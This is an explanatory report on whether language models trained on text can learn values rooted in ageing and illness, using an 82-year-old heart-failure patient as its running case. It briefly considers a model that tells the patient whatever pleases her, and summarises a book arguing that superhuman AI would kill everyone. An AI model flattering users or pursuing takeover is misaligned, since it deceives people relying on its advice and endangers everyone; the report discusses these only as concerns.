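# Can models trained on text learn values that come from living through a human life course?

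## What it means to learn a value from text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about human values mostly from what people have written and from people's ratings of their answers. People form their own values partly through experience, and what they want often changes as they grow old, fall ill, raise children or lose the use of a hand. One open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably on human values, is whether text can convey what people learn about values by living.

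Suppose an 82-year-old woman with heart failure asks a chatbot about a treatment that may add some months to her life. She would probably also lose her independence, because she would need help to wash, dress and eat afterwards. She wants to know what people in her position usually choose, and what she ought to do.

Saying that the chatbot has "learned" the values at stake could mean that it can predict what such patients want, that it gives those wants the right weight when it advises her, or that it understands independence the way someone who is losing it does.

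Prediction is the easiest of these to check, because researchers have asked patients what they prefer. In *End-of-life preferences of elderly patients with chronic heart failure*, Brunner-La Rocca, Rickenbacher and colleagues (2011) questioned people in a trial of 622 heart-failure patients, including 380 who were 75 or older and had a mean age of 82. An interviewer offered each patient a choice between two years in their current health and one year in excellent health, then adjusted the shorter period until the patient found the options equal. Of the 555 who answered, 74% would not give up any time. Patients of 75 and over were a little more willing to trade than younger ones (29% against 20%), but most of them also refused. *Preferences of heart failure patients in daily clinical practice* (2013) used the same kind of trade-off with 100 patients, who were 70 on average, but found that most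 of them (61%) put quality of life above length.

Both studies offered better health in exchange for time, whereas she would gain time but lose function. *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (2002) comes closer to her choice. Nearly all of its 226 participants, who were aged 60 or over and had a limited life expectancy, would accept a light treatment that restored their current health. About three quarters of those would refuse it if they survived with severe functional impairment, even though the alternative was death. A review of older patients with early-stage cancer, *Treatment decision-making and quality of life versus length of life preferences*, includes a study in which 76% of those aged 60 or over would rather live a shorter life than permanently lose the ability to do things like eating and grooming. So a chatbot that had absorbed this literature could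 tell her, with some confidence, that most people say they would decline. It could tell her much less about her own preference. When Brunner-La Rocca and colleagues used age, sex, symptoms and mood to pick out the patients most likely to trade time for health, 52% of the patients they picked still preferred the time.

A doctor who knows what most patients want must still decide what to recommend to a particular patient, which can mean weighing independence against survival when there is no agreed right answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on clinical cases with two mutually exclusive recommendations, each favouring some values over others. Models often acknowledged the values on both sides but repeatedly made the same choice, even on cases that split a panel of US physicians. Most models' priorities fell within the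 physicians' range. The concern is that everyone who asks the same model tends to get the same weighting of values, whereas a patient who sees several doctors may hear several.

Learning a value could also mean understanding it from the inside. *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, by Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, quotes a dictionary definition of lived experience as personal knowledge that comes from first-hand involvement in events and not from representations that other people constructed. On that definition, a model trained on text has no lived experience, because it gets only other people's representations. That settles very little, since an 82-year-old patient has good reason to ask the opinion of a 45-year-old cardiologist, who has never been 82 either. The missing experience matters to her only if it makes the predictions or advice worse.

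A standard for learning a value can require more than prediction without requiring lived experience. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a distinction that Khamassi and colleagues drew in 2024 between weak and strong alignment. Weak alignment means matching the patterns in what people say about values. Strong alignment also requires reasoning about people's intentions and the effects of actions. The chatbots that Khamassi and colleagues tested did well on the first but failed on the second. Those systems are now several generations old, and in any case strong alignment in this sense is a set of reasoning abilities, which a model could have without ever having experiences such as needing help to get out of a chair.

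### How values enter a model

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts how passages from an enormous body of writing continue, and training adjusts its internal settings when it is wrong. Nobody teaches it values during this stage, but it learns what people write about them because this helps it predict the next word. The training text includes both a memoir of widowhood and a table from a heart-failure trial. A group that writes a great deal influences the model more than a group of the same size that writes little.

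The second stage uses human ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

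Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A, which recommends the treatment, and the 20% who prefer answer B are exactly the raters over 75. The best-fitting reward model scores A about 1.39 points above B. That gap reflects the disagreement but not the age divide behind it, so further training favours A for everybody, including our patient. Newer methods skip the separate reward model but still learn from similar comparisons.

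Developers also write down principles for their models, and Anthropic published a long set for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character the company wants Claude to have and says that the document plays a crucial role in training. Two of its instructions apply directly to the case. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life, and it should give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. These are in some tension when an 82-year-old turns down extra months of life, and Claude has to judge how to weigh them. The document also says that Claude emerged from "a vast wealth of human experience" and that it is not a human, which is roughly the problem this report addresses. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training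 material, including rankings of possible answers, so the rater at that step has not lived a human life either.

"Trained on text" is a simplification, because leading models also learn from images and sound. A recording of a breathless patient contains information that a transcript leaves out. But models that learn from recordings are still learning from other people's experience, and no model has gone through aging itself.

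### Values, preferences and the life course

A value here is a lasting view of what matters, such as security or independence, that guides many choices. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as six months at home over ten in a nursing home. Value learning is any process by which an AI system comes to represent or act on human values.

The alignment literature is often imprecise about what a value is. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. One exception was OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which stated that its procedure matched the model to the preferences of a specific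 group, mostly OpenAI's own labellers and researchers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces the use of preferences in place of values to rational choice theory, the tradition in economics that treats a person as having an ordered list of preferences to satisfy.

There are reasons to be cautious about these percentages. Smart and colleagues built their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on learning from human feedback, so the sample was almost certain to rely heavily on preferences. Their annotators agreed about whether a paper defined values 75% of the time. The finding that 53% of papers treat values as static matters most for ageing, but it is also the least reliable, because the annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time, little better than chance.

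The assumption that values are static has some support, though. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory alignment papers tend to borrow, describes values as beliefs tied to emotion that guide action, and holds that they stay fairly fixed through adult life. Our patient may have prized independence just as much at 40. Her body has changed since then, and so have the things that threaten her independence. If that is the usual pattern, a model could learn the value from text and work out the preference from her circumstances. Preferences do change. Brunner-La Rocca and colleagues found that, of the 376 heart-failure patients who answered the trade-off question both at the start and a year later, a quarter gave a different answer, mostly towards giving up less time. Some of that will be noise, since people don't always answer odd questions the same way twice. But *Understanding the Process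 of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which at least allows for a patient who changes her mind.

The life course is the sequence of ages, roles, events and bodily changes that a person lives through in a particular historical period. One woman's might run from a childhood just after the Second World War through work, marriage and widowhood to her first hospital admission. The life course produces three kinds of difference between people.

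- An age effect comes from growing older. She would have risked a major operation at 50, and at 82 she would not, because recovery now takes her longer.
- A cohort effect comes from being born at a particular time. Someone who first used a computer at 60 may stay warier of chatbots for life than someone who grew up with one.
- A period effect changes people of all ages in the same years. The use of chatbots for health questions may be an example: Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* gives survey figures of 16% of US adults in 2024 and 32% in 2025.

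A single survey can't separate the effects of age from those of generation. For *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 44% of those aged 18 to 29 used chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over. Today's young adults may drop the habit as they age, or they may keep it into old age. A model trained on text from one period has the same ambiguity in its data.

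### The argument, and where the loss could occur

The case against learning such values from text has three premises:

1. Some preferences arise only from living through something, such as old age, illness or disability.
2. Text does not fully carry those preferences.
3. What text does not carry, a model cannot recover.

If all three premises are true, a model trained on text will miss part of what people value, however much text it reads. Much philosophical work supports the first premise, particularly work on transformative experiences, which teach people things they could not have known beforehand and change what they prefer. But the first premise alone proves nothing about models, because a man who discovers at 80 that he hates being fed by other people can write that down, and a model can read it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, and how plausible that is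 depends on what "learning" means. A table of people's answers to trade-off questions can record their preferences quite well without conveying the experience behind them, and that may be enough for prediction. The "cannot" in the third premise is also a strong claim, since a model might infer what nobody wrote down from what many people wrote about related things.

Defining success is also complicated because people may adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, as Li points out, following the economist Amartya Sen. If our patient says she can manage without visitors because she has had none for years, a model that learns this preference exactly has arguably learned the wrong thing.

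The loss may happen because the people concerned write little. Very old and very ill people post less, and they are probably scarce among raters, although most papers give no way to check. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don't use chatbots* (2026) suggests that they are also under-represented wherever developers learn from users' reactions. Even asking people directly misses some of them. In the heart-failure trial, an interviewer asked patients the trade-off question in person, and 67 of the 622 still gave no answer at the start. Of those, 13% had dementia, compared with 3% of the patients who answered. The patients who didn't answer were also less physically able and scored worse for depression. The obvious remedy for this kind of loss is to ask more people, in ways that suit them.

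Asking more people would not help if the experience itself can't be put into words. Someone who needs help to wash may learn something about it in the first week that she never manages to convey to her daughter or anyone else. Gautam and colleagues take roughly this view when they argue, following earlier work, that data alone cannot give a full understanding of people's lived experience. The premises mostly refer to this possibility, which is by far the hardest to test because a researcher who wants to show that something was lost has to describe it.

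Finally, the model may have the information and not use it. When nobody mentions an age, models tend to answer like younger people, but this alone does not show that they lack information about older people. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) reports a small pilot in which models acknowledged medical patients' values but made limited use of them. Four models received two patient cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology, with a statement from the patient added, for instance that quality of life mattered more than length. Each model scored how aggressive its own recommendation was on a scale from 1 to 5. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, and their scores moved by 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift (the paper also gives 3% to 7%, which does not fit its own figures).

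It is hard to judge how bad this result is, because nobody knows how far the advice should have moved. A patient's remark about quality of life should not swing a recommendation across the whole scale. Basu ran each combination only once, and no clinician checked the scores. Statements about autonomy moved the advice least, perhaps only because a scale of aggressiveness barely measures autonomy. Still, the design separates whether a value is present in the text from whether a model acts on it, which the argument from lived experience tends to merge. The prompt stated the patient's wish plainly, so missing text does not explain any failure to act on it.

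## Philosophical arguments about what only experience can teach

A patient can write her wishes in a prompt, but being ill may also have taught her something she couldn't put into words. Long before language models existed, philosophers debated whether such knowledge exists. Their arguments help identify the step, if any, at which a model trained on text would fail.

### Mary and the taste of Vegemite

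In the 1980s the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a brilliant scientist called Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Books and a black-and-white television have taught her everything there is to know about the physical world, including how eyes and brains respond to light. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
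2. When she first sees red, she learns what it is like to see it.
3. So there is a fact about seeing red that is not a physical fact.

Jackson wanted to refute physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He later changed his mind, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *There's Something About Mary*, a book of essays on the argument, mentions two papers in which he explains why. But the case against learning values from text depends only on the weaker claim that no amount of reading would have taught Mary what red looks like, which many physicalists accept. A language model that reads about old age is in roughly Mary's position, except that it never goes on to have the experience it has read about.

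The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies nine controversial assumptions behind the argument, including that Mary gains information rather than an ability when she leaves. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, rejected that assumption and held that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. This view, called the ability hypothesis, is still disputed. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* opposes it, while the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that most people who write about it misinterpret Lewis. On his reading, Lewis used "information" in a technical sense, for whatever rules out some of the ways the world might be, and never claimed that Mary learned only abilities.

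Lewis didn't think that reading could replace experience, either. His example was Vegemite, an Australian spread he had never tasted. He wrote of any new experience, "You can't learn it by being told about the experience". If he is right, though, a model lacks a skill rather than a further fact about old age that would complete its picture of what old people want.

The skill is still worth having. Someone who has been badly breathless can imagine how a flight of stairs would feel to our 82-year-old patient without having read about it. A model has to work it out from what breathless people wrote about stairs, hills and making the bed. That may be good enough, and probably is when thousands of people have described climbing stairs while breathless. The model is more likely to fail on a situation unlike anything people have described.

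Whether a model needs the skill to value things correctly is a separate question. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) distinguish knowing what an experience is like from estimating how good or bad it is. Two people can taste the same sugar and one may like it much more, so somebody could know the taste without knowing its value to a particular person. Conversely, people who have never given birth or spent a year in solitary confinement don't know what either is like, but they can judge that prolonged labour is unpleasant and solitary confinement is terrible.

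This is convincing for extreme cases, but our patient's case is less extreme. She has to decide how bad it is to need help with washing compared with losing some months of life, so knowing only that it is bad isn't enough. Researchers can ask people how bad something is, as they did in the heart-failure trial when they asked patients how much time they would give up for better health. Having the experience is one way to find out how much something matters, and it might be the best way for a daughter at the bedside, but a model or a doctor can use other people's answers. So valuing something correctly seems to require facts about how much it matters to people, and knowing what it is like is necessary only where nobody has collected those facts.

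### Choosing an experience that will change you

The philosopher L. A. Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) uses Mary's situation to raise a problem about decisions, with having a first child as the main example. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. She thinks becoming a parent is transformative in both ways for most people.

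The standard theory of rational choice tells people to pick the action with the highest expected utility. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, writes the sum in a form close to this:

EU(a) = Σ P(s given a) × U(a and s)

Here *a* is an action, *s* is a way the world might turn out, *P* is how likely the chooser thinks it is, and *U* is how much she values the result. The sum runs over all the ways things might turn out. For our patient it has two terms:

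EU(accept treatment) = P(it works) × **U(more months, but dependent)** + P(it fails) × U(no extra months)

Her cardiologist can estimate the probabilities, and she has some idea of what failure would mean. The term in bold is the trouble, because she has never lived with that degree of dependence. Paul's argument, adapted from the way Dougherty and colleagues set it out, is:

1. Some choices may lead to an experience that the chooser cannot know in advance.
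2. If she doesn't know what an experience is like, she cannot rationally judge its value for her.
3. If she cannot judge its value, she cannot rationally choose between options when one of them leads to it.
4. So there are major choices that she cannot make rationally.

Paul thinks the chooser can't determine the value with any accuracy at all, which also rules out the usual methods for choosing in ignorance. For instance, picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad requires knowing how bad the outcomes are. Listing "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as a possible outcome doesn't help either, since someone who has never tasted it doesn't know how intense the disgust would be.

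Most critics attack the second premise. Decision theory exists to deal with uncertainty, so the chooser can treat her own future valuation as one more thing she is uncertain about. Pettigrew's example is a person deciding whether to adopt a child. He supposes that 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the same figures described people who had accepted our patient's treatment and lived on with help. If the treatment is certain to work, the sum becomes:

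EU(accept) = 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −3.6 + 1.8 + 1.0 = −0.8

If she values declining at 0, the calculation narrowly favors declining, and she can work this out without knowing what dependence is like. But 70% of the people in the example gave the outcome a positive value, so a model that had learned only what most people thought of the treatment would have recommended it. The recommendation has to take into account how strongly people felt as well as how many felt each way.

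The figures would have to come from people who have had the experience. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a fairground "Mystery Closet" that gives customers an experience they have almost certainly never had before. Thousands have tried it and all of them greatly valued it, so it would surely be reasonable to go in. Testimony is usually more mixed, and then the chooser's expectations should be mixed too. She can also watch how people behave, or reason from similar experiences of her own, as a childless kindergarten teacher might when thinking about parenthood. Dougherty and colleagues also object that almost any decision has some chance of leading to a new experience, so if Paul's argument worked, hardly anyone could decide anything rationally.

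Pettigrew also discusses the philosopher Sarah Moss's point that statistics about a large group may not hold for smaller groups the chooser also belongs to. This difficulty matters more for AI systems than it might seem to. Suppose that among women over 80 who live alone, the shares were 15%, 70% and 15%. The sum would then be +1.8, and our patient should accept. Moss concludes that the original figures didn't give the chooser the kind of knowledge that a rational decision requires. Pettigrew objects that the problem isn't specific to transformative experiences, since a doctor who prescribes a drug with a 98% success rate also faces the possibility that the rate may differ for patients like hers. I think we can accept his point and still find the problem worrying.

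 A model may have read a great deal by and about patients in general and very little by women over 80 who live alone.

Paul has replied to the appeal to testimony in more than one way. In the 2015 paper she imagines Anne, who has always expected children to make her miserable but has a child because, according to statistics, it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre because she thinks Anne is ignoring her own preferences. Dougherty and colleagues disagree, because in their view Anne has learned something about which outcome would satisfy her preferences. In her 2014 book, which Pettigrew quotes, Paul says that people who choose this way give up their authenticity and face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew answers that a person who consults statistics about other parents is using them as evidence about her own values, not adopting society's moral views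 because she can't make up her mind.

In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul has come to accept that expert advice can supply the missing value. But she maintains that advice doesn't teach people what the experience is like, and that they need to understand this to see why its drawbacks are worth accepting. She also argues that if an experience changes what a person cares about, her satisfaction afterwards may not be a good guide to what she should choose now, a problem that better statistics would not solve. Her example is that people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem very happy and content afterwards, which is no reason to have one. Paul sees the choice as partly about what kind of person to become, and thinks nobody else should make it for the person choosing.

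Paul's concession matters more to the question of what models can learn than her remaining objections do. If testimony can supply the missing value, a model can in principle learn that value from testimony. The demand for authenticity applies to the person who chooses, and that person is the patient whether a chatbot or a 45-year-old cardiologist advises her.

The lobotomy problem does apply here. If most patients who accept the treatment say a year later that they are glad they did, they may have found life with a carer better than they had feared, which would be a good reason for our patient to accept. Or they may have stopped caring about things she cares about now. A model that knew every patient's preferences before and after treatment would still have to decide which ones should count, and so would a doctor who had been through the treatment herself.

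### Old age and illness

Most of the examples in this debate are choices, but Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd took up a wider range of cases in *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019). Serious illness, such as heart failure, is an obvious candidate for a transformative experience that nobody chooses. The puzzle about rational choice arises only once the patient has to decide about treatment, and by then she already knows part of what she needs to know. Our patient knows what it is like to be breathless and to give up the garden, but not what it is like to have a stranger wash her.

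Paul doubts she could know what some experiences are like, including a terminal diagnosis, without going through them. She thinks that novels, documentaries and art can teach people a lot about such experiences but can't get them over what she calls the "epistemic wall". Anyone who doubts this, she suggests, should try telling a woman with breast cancer that they know what a terminal diagnosis is like because they have read a novel about one. Her practical advice doesn't depend on getting over the wall. She thinks people should give more credence to the testimony of those who have been through such things than their own imagination would suggest. A model could follow that advice too, if it could tell the testimony of ill people from the much larger amount that healthy people, who often misjudge illness, have written about it.

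Growing old is gradual, unlike a diagnosis. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) counts gradual changes as transformative too, such as the change from being ten to being thirty. Because ageing is slow, a woman of 81 has a fair idea of what 82 will be like, though she had no such idea at 30. She can reason from similar experience, as Dougherty and colleagues describe, because 82 will probably resemble 81. So Paul's argument looks weak for ordinary ageing from one year to the next, and stronger for a stroke or for a young person planning for old age.

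A woman of 82 can also compare what she cares about now with what she cared about at 30. She can say that she used to worry about her career and now worries much more about being a burden. Models get some of these comparisons from memoirs and diaries, but most writing records what somebody thought at one age. Her comparison may also be wrong, because it depends on her memory of what she wanted at 30.

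### Words without a world

Another line of argument starts from the fact that language models have no bodies. People often conflate its two claims: that words get their meaning from links to the world, and that things can matter only to a being that could be harmed.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the claim about meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in what they write, although it has never seen any of the things they write about. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander, chased by a bear, asks for help in making a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no idea what to suggest. The underlying argument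 is:

1. Meaning depends on links between words and things outside language.
2. Text contains only the words.
3. So a system that learns from text alone does not learn what the words mean.

On this view, a model might know that "independence" goes with "dignity" and "carer" but would not connect any of these words with getting out of a chair. The story's prediction about behaviour has not held up well, since current chatbots, which have read far more than two islanders' messages, give usable advice about a huge range of emergencies. Their success doesn't settle whether they know what the words mean, and a defender of the argument can keep denying that they do, however good the advice gets.

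One reply is that the people who wrote the text had bodies and chose their words because of what they saw and felt. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) defend a version of this in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, although they are far from enthusiastic about the models. They argue that models get round the problem of grounding, which is how words connect to the world, rather than solving it. In their view, the models use content that people have already grounded, so any competence they show comes from human experience.

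Their formal framework makes it possible to see what this inheritance includes. Let *h* be a person's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. P_human(h) is the set of statements that an ideally careful person in that situation could draw from reliable written content. P_AI(h) is the set of statements that a user would draw from the model's answer. The model's answer is sound when

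P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that it contains nothing that the careful reader could not have got from the written content. Direct experience of the world appears in the framework as a separate path, open to people and closed to models. But the test for soundness doesn't use that path. Floridi and colleagues accept that a sound answer can be false, if the falsehood was already in the human content. So if otherwise reliable books all underestimate how much the very old enjoy their lives, a model that repeats the mistake passes the test. Models inherit the writers' errors along with their grounding.

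Floridi and colleagues also use the framework to show that an answer is guaranteed to be sound for everyone who might have typed a given prompt only if every statement in it holds in all of their situations. Suppose a man of 40 and a woman of 82 both ask whether to have a major operation, and neither mentions age. Few statements about the decision may hold for both of them. A model would do better to ask how old they are, which requires no experience of being either age.

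People also get many of their values through language. LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that any two agents need linguistic communication to align their values robustly, and points to children, who pick up subtle norms and goals largely by talking with adults. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) are more pessimistic about text, claiming in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* that current techniques cannot learn a complex value such as dignity from descriptions of example situations. In their tests, chatbots answered well when asked outright whether a man who spat in front of a beggar had violated the beggar's dignity, but nearly always missed the value at stake in four scenarios that didn't mention it.

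Khamassi and colleagues think people usually learn about dignity by discussing stories, myths and personal examples. These discussions are mostly language, but unlike a training corpus, they include another person who can tell a child that she has misunderstood. Models get some correction from human raters, but a 30-year-old rater is not well placed to notice when a model misunderstands what it is like to be 82.

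### Whether anything can matter without a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades criticising artificial intelligence, and his *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) is a late statement of the case. He argued that people notice what is relevant in a situation because they have bodies, needs and practical skills, and that a machine following rules for symbols has none of these. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a biological version. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves out of food and energy, and they die if the process stops. Whatever helps the process is good for them and whatever threatens it is bad, which for Heylighen is where value comes from. Evolution has also given animals internal stand-ins for natural selection. An animal that dislikes bitterness spits out a poisonous berry before the berry can kill it. As an argument about models,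 this becomes:

1. Things are good or bad for a being only if it has to maintain itself and could fail.
2. Language models do not maintain themselves.
3. So nothing is good or bad for a language model.

One can doubt the first premise, which turns an account of how values arose into a condition for having any. But even if the argument succeeds, models could still learn what is good or bad for people, and Heylighen accepts this. He holds that models absorb human values implicitly from patterns in text, and that most human values are implicit, meaning that people rely on them without being able to state them. An old man who complains that his son has put labels on all the kitchen cupboards may never use the word "independence", but a reader can tell what is bothering him. If models can pick up values in this way, they aren't limited to the values that people have spelled out.

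Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an intelligent agent needs no body. They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. Prediction doesn't need grounding, they say, as language models have shown. The other three need an environment that responds consistently to the agent's actions, but that environment can be digital. To those who tie intelligence to staying alive, they reply that survival is just a very difficult, long-running goal that another goal of similar difficulty could replace.

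Much of this depends on the definition, as Ma and Narayanan acknowledge. They class emotion and consciousness as features of specifically human intelligence and leave them out. That is reasonable for asking whether a machine without a body could run a business, but it excludes much of what people mean when they say a machine could not understand being old. Their account of motivation is more relevant. It holds that an agent needs something outside its symbols to rank some states as better than others, and it gives training on human ratings as an example of how a language model gets such a ranking. If so, the model's ranking is grounded in the judgments of its raters, few of whom are likely to be in their eighties.

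Some people who think about alignment would extend the idea of value to the body itself. Bodies regulate blood pressure, temperature and much else without our awareness, and one could count these as goals that no survey of preferences would pick up. But such a goal can be bad for the person, as it is for our patient. In heart failure, the kidneys respond to poor circulation by holding on to salt and water, which puts more strain on the heart, so doctors prescribe drugs to counteract this. Even if bodies do have values, living in one is a poor way to learn about them. A model can learn more about kidneys from a physiology textbook than our patient has learned from living with hers for 82 years.

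### Knowing what people care about, and caring

A fraudster who preys on widowers may understand loneliness very well, and may even be lonely himself. But he does not care about the people he deceives, and knowing more about widowhood would not make him care.

The arguments about Mary, transformative choice and the octopus are all about knowing what an experience is like, what it is worth to somebody, or what a word means. Testimony and inherited grounding are fairly good replies to those arguments, but they don't show that a model that knows what our patient values will act on that knowledge. Only the argument from vulnerability is about caring, and it has almost no bearing on knowledge.

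Some of the people most worried about AI rely almost entirely on this distinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, a page on the book's website, argues that learning from human writing makes a system more inclined to value what people value, but not by enough to help much. It argues that models have learned facts about words like "love" and "kindness" because those facts help to predict text, and that this doesn't mean a more advanced system would steer towards love or kindness as people understand them. Heylighen disagrees. He thinks that language models have no drives of their own that could compete with the values they have absorbed, and that the real difficulty is getting them to apply those values intelligently. Neither position depends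 on whether a model has lived through stages of human life such as old age.

"Caring" can also mean two things. One is feeling concern, which may well require something like a vulnerable body. The other is being reliably disposed to act in someone's interests, even when that is inconvenient. Our patient would probably like her cardiologist to feel concern, but he can still give her good advice if he is too tired late in the week to feel any. A model without feelings might do the same. But it could also know everything written about old age and still tell her whatever would please her, so researchers would have to look at what it recommends when the honest answer is not the one she hopes to hear.

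## Panel studies of ageing, generation and values

The philosophical arguments are based on the assumption that growing older changes what people care about. According to an old idea in sociology, however, people settle what matters to them when they are young, and the old differ from the young mainly because they were young at a different time. If that is right, a model advising our 82-year-old patient needs information about people born in 1944 more than information about being 82.

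### Generations and life courses

The sociologist Karl Mannheim gave the classic account of generations in *The Problem of Generations* (Mannheim, 1952), an essay from the late 1920s. He compared a generation to a social class. People born in the same years and the same society share a position in history, which makes some experiences available to them and rules out others. He thought that early impressions harden into a "natural view of the world", which people use to make sense of later events. In his view, even someone who spends her life rejecting the outlook she grew up with still forms her views in relation to it.

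A generation in Mannheim's sense needs shared formative events as well as a shared birth year. Young Prussians and young Chinese in 1800 had no such events in common, so they weren't one generation. People who do share such events may still react in opposite ways, as the romantic conservatives and the liberals did in early nineteenth-century Germany.

Mannheim also distinguished memories people acquire for themselves from those they take over from others, and he thought only the first kind had real binding power. By that standard, everything a model learns from text is taken over from others. His theory also suggests that models differ from people in the order in which they learn about events. People live through events in sequence, so early events affect how they interpret later ones. In pretraining, a model processes passages from 1950 and 2020 more or less shuffled together, so nothing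 in its training corresponds to youth.

The sociologist Glen Elder extended the picture from youth to the whole of life. Elder (1994), in *Time, human agency, and social change*, names four themes of life-course research:

- Lives take shape in a particular historical time and place.
- The effect of an event depends on when in life it comes.
- Lives are linked, so a father's unemployment also happens to his children.
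- People have agency, meaning that they make choices within the limits their circumstances set.

The *Research* page on Elder's website adds that people develop throughout life, which fits poorly with the idea that they settle their values in youth.

Elder's best-known book, *Children of the Great Depression* (1974), came out of research on Californians born in the 1920s. Those born at the start of the decade were teenagers in the worst years and could take jobs to help their families, while those born at its end were small children. Elder found that hardship did the most harm to boys in the younger group. Members of "the Depression generation" therefore had quite different experiences.

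The political scientist Ronald Inglehart applied the idea of formative years to values. According to Schwartz's *Basic Human Values*, Inglehart showed that older people in much of the world put more weight than younger people on economic and physical security, and less on self-expression and quality of life. He attributed this to generation, arguing that people who grew up with poverty or danger value security more throughout their lives than people who grew up in the prosperity after the Second World War.

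### Schwartz's map of values

Most recent research on the question uses Schwartz's list of ten basic values. The table shows each value's underlying goal and its correlation with age among about 35,000 European Social Survey participants in 20 countries.

| Value | Goal | Correlation with age |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Safety and stability | 0.26 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | 0.32 |
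| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | 0.33 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to you | 0.13 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 0.15 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | −0.08 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | −0.37 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | −0.33 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | −0.26 |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | −0.09 |

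Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, so power, at the bottom of the table, sits next to security, at the top. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who keeps looking for novelty will find it hard to keep up old customs. The circle has two main axes, one running from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

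Researchers measure values with questionnaires. One version describes a person, such as a man who wants a lot of money and expensive things, and asks how similar the respondent is to him. Researchers then usually subtract each respondent's average rating from her scores, so that the results show which values she ranks above others, not how highly she tends to rate everything.

The correlations with age are moderate. Even for stimulation, which has the largest correlation, age accounts for only about 14% of the differences between people. Schwartz offers three explanations for the overall pattern: older generations grew up with less security, ageing bodies make novelty more threatening, and stages of life such as child-rearing and widowhood change what people can pursue. All three predict roughly the same correlations, so finding them doesn't show which explanation is right.

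### Why age and generation are so hard to separate

The difficulty comes from a piece of arithmetic:

age = year of survey − year of birth

In a single survey the year is the same for everybody, so people who are 40 years older were also born 40 years earlier. Repeating the survey helps less than one might expect. Suppose researchers ask three groups how important security is to them, on a scale from 0 to 100, and get these (invented) averages:

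| Born | Score in 2006 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 60 (aged 60) | 70 (aged 80) |
| 1966 | 50 (aged 40) | 60 (aged 60) |
| 1986 | 40 (aged 20) | 50 (aged 40) |

Ageing alone could explain all six numbers in the table, if the security score is 30 + age/2 and so rises by half a point a year. But the numbers would be the same if ageing had no effect, each group had formed a score of 60, 50 or 40 in its youth, and some event between the surveys, perhaps a financial crisis or a pandemic, had raised everybody's score by 10. Following the same individuals wouldn't show which explanation is right, because each of them gains 10 points either way.

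Only future data can distinguish the two explanations. People born in 1986 will turn 80 in 2066. Their score will be 70 by then if ageing explains the table, but will still be 50, unless something else happens, if generation and a one-off event explain it.

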